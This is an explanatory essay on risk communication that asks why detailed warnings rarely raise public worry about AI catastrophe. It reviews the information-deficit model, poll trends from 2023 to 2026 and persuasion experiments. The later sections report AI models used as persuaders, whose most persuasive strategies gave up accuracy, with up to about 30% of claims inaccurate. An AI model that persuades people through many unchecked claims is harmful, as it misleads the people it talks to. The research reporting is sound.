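# Why detailed risk information often fails to move public concern about AI

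## How information is supposed to change concern about a risk

Risk communication is the study of how people learn about dangers and what they then believe, feel and do. One puzzle in the field is that a person can read a careful argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, understand it, find it fairly convincing, and still worry about AI no more than before.

Many people who campaign on AI risk expect information to raise concern. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the think tank CeSIA, estimated in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had one serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Segerie gives this as the main reason they are not worried, though he doubts that a single conversation would be enough. Researchers call the general idea the information-deficit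 model, the assumption that people don't share experts' concern because they lack facts, so supplying facts will close the gap.

### What the warnings are about

"AI risk" covers several dangers, and a message about one of them may leave a listener's view of the others untouched.

Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording specifies how severe the outcome is but not what causes it.

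Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its makers or users did not intend. It can cause anything from a deleted file to an existential catastrophe.

Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing a pathogen. The system does what its user wants, and the harm comes from the user's intent.

Present harms of AI are those already happening or close to happening, such as job loss, bias, misinformation and harm to children. People can often judge these from their own experience, without following an argument about future AI.

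Even specialists who discuss AI risk in the same forum often have different dangers in mind. Segerie's post includes a count of terms used in the 1,534 written submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, a consultation on AI governance. "Cyber" appears in 518 of them, 32 discuss biological risk, 15 mention superintelligence and one mentions "takeover". The differences are large, though the count misses submissions that describe the same danger in other terms.

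### The information-deficit model and its critics

The model comes from an older worry that the public knew little about science. In 1983 the American political scientist Jon Miller defined scientific literacy as a grasp of basic scientific words and facts, how science works, and the policy issues it raises. By that standard most American adults were scientifically illiterate. *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) describes how this finding led to calls for more science education, and identifies the underlying assumption that everyone will interpret the same facts in the same way and support science as a result. In Britain, the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), from a group chaired by the scientist Walter Bodmer, said that scientists had a duty to communicate with the public.

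Opponents of the deficit model gave it its name. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traced the name to a draft paper that Brian Wynne, a British scholar of science and society, wrote for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. She also looked for the model in the Bodmer report, which critics usually blame for it, and could not really find it. The report mostly supports her conclusion. It says that wider understanding "will not automatically lead to a consensus about the best answer", and promises only better-informed decisions. It does say that hostility to science weakened British industry and that some of the public seemed to demand zero risk, so the critics' reading is understandable. Still, few people probably ever held the model in its pure form.

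In the 1980s, many experts thought the public worried too much about risks such as nuclear power, and hoped that facts would calm people down. AI campaigners think the public worries too little, and hope that facts will alarm people. Both groups expect information to change how much people worry, but evidence that facts fail to reassure people is not necessarily evidence that facts fail to worry them.

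Wynne's best-known evidence concerns reassurance. In May 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, saying the ban would last about three weeks, and then extended it indefinitely. The scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium. But the Cumbrian hills have acid peat, from which plants reabsorb caesium, and sheep eat the plants. Farmers lost money by following official advice to keep their lambs.

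The farmers also lived near Sellafield, a nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957 amid great official secrecy. Many of them suspected that the caesium came from there. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in typical Sellafield material, and that the samples matched Chernobyl. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) reports that sceptical farmers often explained their doubts to interviewers by talking about the 1957 fire. At first the interviewers did not recognise this as an answer. The farmers were explaining why they did not believe the people making the isotope argument, and a better lesson on isotopes would not have addressed that objection. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl.

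Wynne concluded that people judge information together with the institution that delivers it. The tests he lists include whether the experts' earlier predictions came true, whether they admit mistakes, whom they work for, and whether they pay attention to what other people know. Researchers failed the last test when the farmers warned them that hill sheep would lose condition if fenced in for an experiment. They went ahead anyway, and later abandoned the experiment because the sheep lost condition. The interviews come from one community with an unusual history, so they don't establish how often distrust stops a message, but they do show that people can disregard expert advice for good reasons.

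Professional risk communicators learned similar lessons by trial and error. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes the stages they went through. At first they thought it was enough to get the numbers right, then to tell people the numbers, then to explain them. Next they compared the risk with others that people already accepted, pointed to the benefits, treated people with respect, and finally made them partners in the decision. Each stage added to the earlier ones, so the numbers still had to be right. Fischhoff also noted that experts and laypeople can agree on how many deaths a technology causes in an average year and still disagree about how risky it is. One likely reason is that laypeople give more weight to the possibility of a catastrophe.

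By 2000 a House of Lords committee was criticising the deficit model, and in 2026 the Royal Society described a broad shift towards two-way dialogue. Simis and colleagues think many scientists still keep to the model because their training teaches them to change their minds when the facts change, and they expect the same of others. People can reject the model and still think information is useful. Simis and colleagues accept that knowledge can matter, though it often counts for less than trust. *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think* (Besley and Yeo, 2026) argues that the evidence shows only a weak link between textbook science knowledge and favourable attitudes to science, and that information about risks, benefits, social norms and what a person can do has a much better record.

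### From exposure to action

We can split "getting through to people" into steps. Suppose Denise, a garden centre manager, gets an essay on AI catastrophe from her nephew and reads it to the end.

| Link in the chain | A question that measures it | Denise after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Did she see the message? | Yes |
| Understanding | Can she restate the argument? | Yes, quite well |
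| Perceived likelihood | What chance does she give an AI catastrophe? | 15%, up from 5% |
| Concern | How worried is she, from 0 to 10? | 3, as before |
| Salience | Which problems does she think most important? | Housing and health care, as before |
| Policy support | Does she favour compulsory safety tests for AI? | Yes; she was unsure before |
| Action | Has she written to a politician, given money or changed her vote? | No |

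The essay tripled Denise's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe but didn't change how worried she was. A researcher would report a success if they asked only about likelihood and a failure if they asked only about concern. Her answers also show that people don't always follow the chain step by step. Denise came to support safety tests without becoming more worried, perhaps because she gives up nothing by agreeing to a sensible-sounding rule. Someone else might start to worry because a friend does, and learn the arguments afterwards.

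Segerie's post distinguishes concern from salience, which are easy to confuse. Concern is the worry people express when a pollster asks about AI, and salience is whether they mention AI when the pollster asks what is on their minds. People may express worry about AI when asked but never bring it up themselves.

Campaigners disagree about the step at which information fails to raise concern. Segerie blames a lack of exposure, at least among policymakers. *From catastrophic to concrete* (2025), which the think tank CFG wrote with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that people hear the warning about extinction but fail to engage with it because they avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth, and find nothing in the story that relates to themselves. Campaigners therefore need more meetings if Segerie is right, but more meetings with the same message will achieve little if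 the CFG paper is right.

### How researchers measure a change

The best way to find out whether a message works is a randomised comparison. Suppose a researcher randomly divides 400 people into two groups of 200. One group reads Denise's essay, and the other, the control group, reads an essay of the same length about coastal erosion. Everyone then rates their concern about AI from 0 to 10. The average is 5.9 among those who read Denise's essay and 5.5 in the control group. The difference of 0.4 points is the estimated treatment effect, which is the difference in outcome between people randomly shown a message and people not shown it. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, apart from chance differences.

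Chance can still affect the result considerably. If individual answers have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) of 2 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 0.4 points. The true effect could then be anywhere from almost zero to 0.8 points, so even 400 people is a small sample for detecting an effect of this size.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often compare them by dividing the treatment effect by the standard deviation, which gives a standardised effect size. Here that is 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2, which is small by a common convention. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. Segerie cites work by Broockman and Kalla on deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold ten-minute conversations on people's doorsteps, and puts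 its effect at about 0.08. That would move the same person to about the 53rd percentile. An average rise of 0.4 points might mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one reader in ten moved by four points and the rest didn't change.

A before-and-after survey is much easier to run without a control group, but the results are much harder to interpret. Suppose both groups' average concern was 5.2 when measured a week before the experiment. A researcher who followed only the essay readers would see concern rise by 0.7 points and credit the essay with all of it, even though the control group rose by 0.3 points without reading about AI, perhaps because of something in the news.

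Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes, followed by a moderated conversation and audience questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. However, 61% of them gave the same answer both times, while 33% went up and 7% went down. The answer options were ranges up to 20 percentage points wide, so some people who gave the same answer may have changed their estimate slightly. The survey also asked how confident people were in their estimates and whether reducing the risk should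 be a global priority, but it did not ask how worried they were, so it gives some evidence about perceived likelihood but very little about concern.

Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise the arguments caused. Part of it may be a demand effect, in which participants change their answers because they guess what the researcher hopes to find. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the talk may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers, and that anonymous polling only partly removes that pressure. Randomisation does not remove demand effects. In the invented experiment, only the essay readers have much reason to guess that the researcher wants them to worry. If that guess adds 0.1 points to their average, the real effect is 0.3 points, or 0.15 in standardised terms. Researchers can reduce the problem by disguising the study's purpose, or by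 asking again days later in what looks like an unrelated survey. Social pressure can also lead people to hide their opinions. Wynne's farmers kept their doubts about Sellafield out of media interviews, partly because their relatives and neighbours worked there.

Campaigns often use a cheaper method called forced choice, in which a researcher shows people two messages and asks which is more worrying or more convincing. If 70 people in 100 pick a message about jobs over one about extinction, the researcher learns which message more people pick, but not whether either one raises concern. Asking people to rate a single message has a similar weakness, as the informal American poll in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) shows. The average rating of how compelling people found each argument for AI risk fell between 2 and 3, and so did the average rating of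 the control argument.

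## What people have said about AI risk from 2023 to late 2026

In 2023 most Americans already told pollsters that AI could be dangerous. Three years later, very few named it among the issues that mattered most to them. Concern about extinction from AI has also risen, mostly on the political left. Any account of why warnings fail has to explain all three findings.

Public opinion on AI is hard to track. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, notes that most surveys only give a snapshot. A comparison over time is sound if the same pollster asks the same kind of sample the same question with the same answer options. Most pairs of AI polls differ in at least one of these respects.

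### The starting point in 2023

In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults online and adjusted the results to match the population. In their daily lives, 72% worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Nine percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. When asked to pick the most likely cause of extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, the lowest share for any of the five specific threats listed. More people expected AI to do good (48%) than harm (31%).

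Among the same people, 51% supported a pause on some AI research, 25% opposed it, and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, also found broad support for regulation in a separate national survey from 2023. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told the polling company YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to the radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023).

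About three-quarters of each party's supporters accepted in 2023 that AI might threaten humanity, while just over a quarter of adults worried about AI at least a fair amount day to day.

### Concern over time

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". This is the most useful poll series on extinction because the wording has stayed the same.

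| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Rethink Priorities quotes the first figure. The second comes from YouGov (2023), which had 1,989 respondents, and the low of 36% comes from a survey of 1,110 adults that MarketingProfs summarised in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) then recorded a six-point rise in three months, and YouGov (2026) recorded 45% the following spring. The last two polls had about 1,100 respondents each, which gives each a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin on the difference between two such polls is about 5.5 points, so the nine-point rise from late 2024 to spring 2026 is probably real, but it only returned concern to its April 2023 level.

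Rethink Priorities repeated its question about everyday worry in Pulse, a survey of about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. The share who worried only a little or not at all had fallen from 72% to 56%. Jamie E and David_Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, estimate a 59% probability that a randomly chosen American in early 2025 would be more worried than one chosen in April 2023, where 50% would mean no change. The figure was only 51% when they compared early 2025 with the summer of 2024. Most of the rise had happened by that summer, and they thought worry might be levelling off.

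So everyday worry grew over the same two years in which concern about extinction fell from 46% to 37%. People were apparently worrying more about other effects of AI. Jobs may be one of them. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) describes growing worry over several years and a particular fear among the young that AI will take jobs. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would have a negative effect on society also rose, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026.

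### The polls of September and October 2026

In September 2026, when warnings from inside the AI companies were in the news, a CBS News poll found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

In a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults, 63% saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The title of Landymore's (2026) article on the poll, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, uses a strong word for people who chose "moderate". The article adds that 17% were "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, while 22% saw a very small risk or none.

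Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the highest figure. In this national poll, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). But when they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

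Two other polls asked about AI more generally. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, conducted between 24 and 28 September. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

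Several of these results look like evidence of a sudden change, but few of them are:

- Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) compares the 39% with 36% a month earlier. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance could easily produce that difference.
- Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March.
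- The AP-NORC figure of 64% is close to the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from a survey that February. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, and the AP-NORC answers leave room for almost nobody in that position. If Pew's undecided people had had to choose, its figure might have been well above 64%. In May, 71% had said "too fast" in a poll by YouGov (2026).

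Opinion about who controls AI changed earlier and more clearly. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The share of respondents who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, and the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%.

YouGov's comparison of 2023 and 2026 is the best evidence that concern about extinction has grown. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates became much less concerned, the national total must have risen above its 2023 level. It had not done so by April 2026, so most of the increase probably came in the next five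 months.

In November 2025, CFG and its co-authors, discussing the failure of extinction warnings, saw no strong evidence that public concern about existential risk was growing. This was reasonable at the time, because YouGov's latest figure was 43%, higher than a year earlier but still below the April 2023 figure. By September 2026, the claim still held for conservatives but not for liberals.

A party gap has also opened on other questions. In YouGov's poll of late May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. Because the polls came from different pollsters, the size of the change is uncertain. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also found a gap in September, when 53% of Democrats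 and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in September 2026, after a week of similar warnings. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland), and only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

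### How wording and answer format change the result

Poll results vary most on how many people expect AI to destroy humanity. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said that extinction because of AI was likely (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Other polls produced very different numbers.

| Pollster | Date | Answer | Share |
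|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | AI very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, with no time limit | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | At least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | At least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |

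The differences between the YouGov, The Argument and Politico results more likely reflect question wording than changes in opinion. On their own, the three polls suggest that belief in an AI catastrophe fell from 44% to 27% in three years and then more than doubled in three months. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% may well call it moderate and would hardly call extinction likely. Time limits also matter, because a question without one covers the whole future.

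"Concerned" is even vaguer than "likely". Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might take YouGov's question to be about how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel, so it asked about everyday worry separately. Answers also aren't always consistent. Early in 2026, 41% told YouGov they were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, and that spring 45% were concerned about AI doing so. Since AI is a technology, the first figure should have been at least as high as the second. The gap is small enough to be chance, but people may also think of AI catastrophe more readily when the question names AI.

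How a survey describes AI can also affect the answers. Early in 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9% of its respondents expected more good than harm. Within a few months, 48% expected the same in a Rethink Priorities survey that did not use that description and offered more answer options. Rethink Priorities was not sure what caused the difference, but suspected that Monmouth's phrase made people imagine something hostile.

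The way people enter an answer can affect the probability they give. AI Impacts asked how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered". People who pressed a button showing a range gave substantially lower answers than those who typed a number or moved a slider. The organisers suspect that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low probabilities seem more acceptable. Across all three formats, the median was 11%, but a minority of very high answers pulled the average up to 24%, so a journalist could fairly report either figure.

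If a choice of buttons can change people's answers this much, many of them probably had no number in mind beforehand. Many stated probabilities of doom don't look like settled beliefs, which people would repeat next week in answer to a differently worded question and take into account when making decisions. One participant in the AI Impacts poll rated an argument for AI risk 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

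People may also give a high number to express general pessimism. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 51% of Americans thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within the next millennium, from any cause. Someone with that outlook might agree that AI could end the human race even if they hadn't thought much about AI.

Surveys could also understate concern if people are embarrassed to admit that they expect a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities tested this by asking people to guess what share of Americans would call extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18%, double the 9% who called it that likely themselves. Some people may have hidden their own view, or they may have overestimated how alarmed others were.

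### Where AI ranks among public problems

AI has ranked low when people compare it with other problems, no matter how much concern they express when a pollster raises the subject. In the Seismic survey of June 2025, people in the five countries ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. A year later, only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their top two issues.

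The Argument also reported that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. Since 27% thought extinction likely, about 2% must have held that view and ranked AI as a top issue. So only about 7% of those who expected AI to wipe out humanity put it among their top two issues (approximate because of rounding), compared with 6% of all voters. Knowing that a voter thought extinction likely was therefore almost no help in predicting whether they prioritized AI. The title says the others who thought extinction likely "don't care", but a person with two choices may care a great deal about the issue in third place.

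Extinction ranks low even among worries about AI. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63% were very concerned about misleading fake video and audio, 54% about loss of privacy and 45% about job replacement. Many also expected AI to affect mainly other people, with 61% saying it would affect society a lot and 19% saying it would affect their own lives a lot.

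Both rankings of AI against other problems predate the warnings of September 2026, so AI may have moved up the list since. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed for their October article, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity. But he told them his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

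## Whether knowing more makes people more worried

Polls measure how worried people are, but they can't show whether a better-informed public would worry more. The information-deficit model predicts that people who know more about a technology will see it more as experts do, and that people who learn something new about it will change their minds. Surveys give the first prediction weak support, because attitudes to science differ only slightly between people who know more and people who know less. Experiments support the second more strongly, and some changed beliefs substantially.

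### Scientific knowledge and attitudes to science

*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) is the standard meta-analysis on the first prediction. The researchers analysed raw data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. Each survey included a short quiz, with true-or-false statements such as "Lasers work by focusing sound waves" (false), and questions about attitudes, such as whether modern science does more harm than good. The researchers estimated how attitudes varied with quiz scores among people of the same age, sex and education. They made 499 of these estimates, for different surveys and topics, and averaged them.

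The average correlation between quiz scores and favourable attitudes to science was 0.08. Someone who scored one standard deviation above the mean was only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable, so quiz scores explained less than 1% of the differences in attitude. For attitudes to science in general, the correlation was 0.14. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, found a similar correlation, 0.16, in a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries. People who knew more were more favourable in every country except Morocco. However, the survey measured knowledge with only three questions, one of which was whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine.

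The link also depended on the topic. General science knowledge had almost no relationship with attitudes to genetically modified food, and a slightly negative one with attitudes to environmental science. One statement used to measure environmental attitudes was that modern science would solve environmental problems "with little change to our way of life". Perhaps people who knew more found that harder to believe. If so, they would count as less favourable to science because they were more worried about the environment.

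Information may still matter despite these small numbers. Knowing how lasers work gives people no reason to change their minds about modified tomatoes, and quizzes on genetics predicted attitudes to modified food better than general quizzes did. Knowledge can also push people in opposite directions. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study in which people who knew a lot about agricultural biotechnology tended to be either strongly for it or strongly against it. The average effect across both groups could be close to zero even if knowledge had strongly affected each. A survey also can't show how people would react to learning about a danger that hardly any of them have heard of.

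The correlation could also be too high because of confounding, in which a third factor influences both things being compared. A chemist's daughter might grow up liking science, read a lot about it and approve of it, without the reading having caused the approval. When Sturgis and colleagues adjusted for schooling, income and other differences between people and countries, their unstandardised estimate fell from 0.24 to 0.19. Adjusting for trust in scientists, which they did not do, might lower it further. Allum and colleagues made no claim about cause.

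Whether knowledge makes people more or less worried depends on what there is to know. Learning that a nuclear reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb gives people a reason to worry less about nuclear power, while learning that carbon dioxide can stay in the air for centuries gives them a reason to worry more about the climate. Sturgis and colleagues mention a study in which people who knew more about the science of biofuels thought them riskier. The legal scholar Dan Kahan has argued from data on science literacy and polarisation that group identity can also affect whether knowledge makes people more or less worried.

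### Knowledge and use of AI

People who know more about AI have mostly been less worried about it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews several examples. In a series of German studies, people with more knowledge of AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. American graduate students in computer science and analytics were more positive about AI than the general public. In another study, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, though not autonomous weapons. In the paper's own survey of 1,330 American adults in May 2024, experience with tools such as ChatGPT was one of the factors linked to their level of concern.

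Confounding is a serious problem in these studies because people who like AI are more likely to study it and try it, while people who dislike it may avoid it. The studies also usually define "knowledge" as familiarity with the technology rather than with the arguments about catastrophe. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails learns that it is useful and sometimes wrong, but very little about whether people could control a much more capable system.

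Worry about AI rose in the Rethink Priorities surveys between 2023 and 2025, as chatbots spread. It should have fallen if using chatbots itself made people calmer. This doesn't prove that use makes people worry, because other things changed in those years, including the news. But campaigners and companies should be careful about assuming that familiarity will determine how worried people are.

Knowing about AI policy does not necessarily mean wanting more of it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more likely to have heard of the European Union's planned AI law. Support for legal requirements depended more on people's politics and on whether they thought the EU's rules were adequate.

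All this survey evidence on knowledge and worry was gathered by 2024, before the warnings of September 2026. The relationship may have changed since then, because people who follow AI closely now have more bad news to know about.

### A short explanation of global warming

Experiments avoid most of these problems because the researcher decides who gets the information. None of the experiments below were about AI catastrophe, which a small set of other studies covers. Most of them measured belief or agreement rather than worry.

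In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark found that hardly anyone knew how global warming works. Sunlight reaches Earth largely as visible light. Earth absorbs it and gives off the energy as infrared light, which greenhouse gases absorb, so the energy escapes slowly. When people add greenhouse gases, it escapes even more slowly, and Earth warms. Of 270 people surveyed in San Diego parks and a community college, 12% mentioned gases trapping heat and none mentioned the difference between visible and infrared light. Yet 80% accepted that global warming was happening, most of them without knowing how it worked.

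Ranney and Clark then wrote a 400-word explanation, which takes about two minutes to read. In an online experiment with 80 psychology students at Berkeley, average understanding rose from 3.8 to 6.5 on a scale from 0 to 9. Acceptance of global warming rose from 6.20 to 6.54 on a scale from 1 to 9, and was 6.44 about four days later. Understanding rose by 30% of the length of its scale, and acceptance by about 4%. The phrase "transform attitudes" in the article's subtitle, which describes what scientific information can do, overstates this change in acceptance.

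The result also held outside the university. Among 38 Americans recruited online, acceptance rose from 6.3 to 6.6, and the gain remained at a retest five or six days later. Conservatives gained about as much as liberals, although chance could easily hide a moderate difference in a sample this small. The main comparisons were between answers given before and after, so some of the gain might come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Ranney and Clark checked for this in their student experiments by not questioning some participants beforehand, and found no sign of it.

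Information can also make people less likely to accept that a risk is real. In an experiment with 104 students, cherry-picked statistics of the kind that climate sceptics publicise lowered acceptance of global warming and made the students much less confident in what they knew.

### Facts compared with other ways of persuading

Conspiracy theories look like a harder test, because many psychologists have thought that people believe them out of distrust or to signal loyalty to a group, so counter-evidence would achieve little. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI system reduced such beliefs by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in two experiments, which are large effects by the usual conventions. The experiments left open why the conversations worked. People might have trusted the machine, enjoyed a polite conversation, or found the evidence convincing.

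*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,193 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued against the theory, and the participant rated their confidence again. In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

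| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI gives replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change, removing facts, clearly weakened the effect. About two-thirds of the effect disappeared, even though the AI still said that the theory was false, told more stories and appealed more to empathy. But most versions had only about 130 participants, so a change that removed a third of the effect could have gone undetected.

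The second experiment added a control group, who talked to the AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points in the control group. Of those who first thought their theory was more likely true than false, 23% came to think it was more likely false, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most people became less sure without giving up the belief. The standard conversation also reduced belief among people who had little trust in AI, though by somewhat less.

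Facts have also been persuasive on ordinary political questions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They gave each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or providing facts and evidence. Models told to focus on facts moved people by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral appeals and an imitation of deep canvassing persuaded people less than that basic instruction did. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

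That last figure is a correlation, since a strategy that adds facts also changes other things about a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later came closer to testing the cause. In its experiment, AI persuaded people better than elite competitive debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers forced it to write at human speed and length, it made about 12, and its advantage over the debaters vanished. These limits also made the AI less enjoyable to talk to, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference. But people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell the most.

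### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of the AI models' claims as accurate, but the most persuasive strategies and models were often the least accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 78% of claims were accurate under other strategies, compared with 62% when it concentrated on facts. About 30% of claims were inaccurate in the combination of model and method that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated would be most persuasive.

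The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from falsehood. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly. The audience didn't notice them. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up.

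A campaigner who wants to change opinion quickly has an incentive to make many claims and check them later. This seems unwise for anyone who will need to persuade the same people again. The farmers Wynne studied judged scientists partly by whether their earlier statements had turned out to be true, and people who don't notice an error during a conversation may still read about it afterwards.

### How long the effects last

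Most of the persuasion wears off, but not all. In Ranney and Clark's experiment with Berkeley students, about 70% of the rise in acceptance remained after four days. In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In their 2026 follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

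These experiments used different messages and topics, so their figures can't be combined into a single curve. Still, they suggest that a campaign that relies on one good conversation will lose most of its effect within a year. Politeness towards the researcher also doesn't easily explain an effect that lasts for months.

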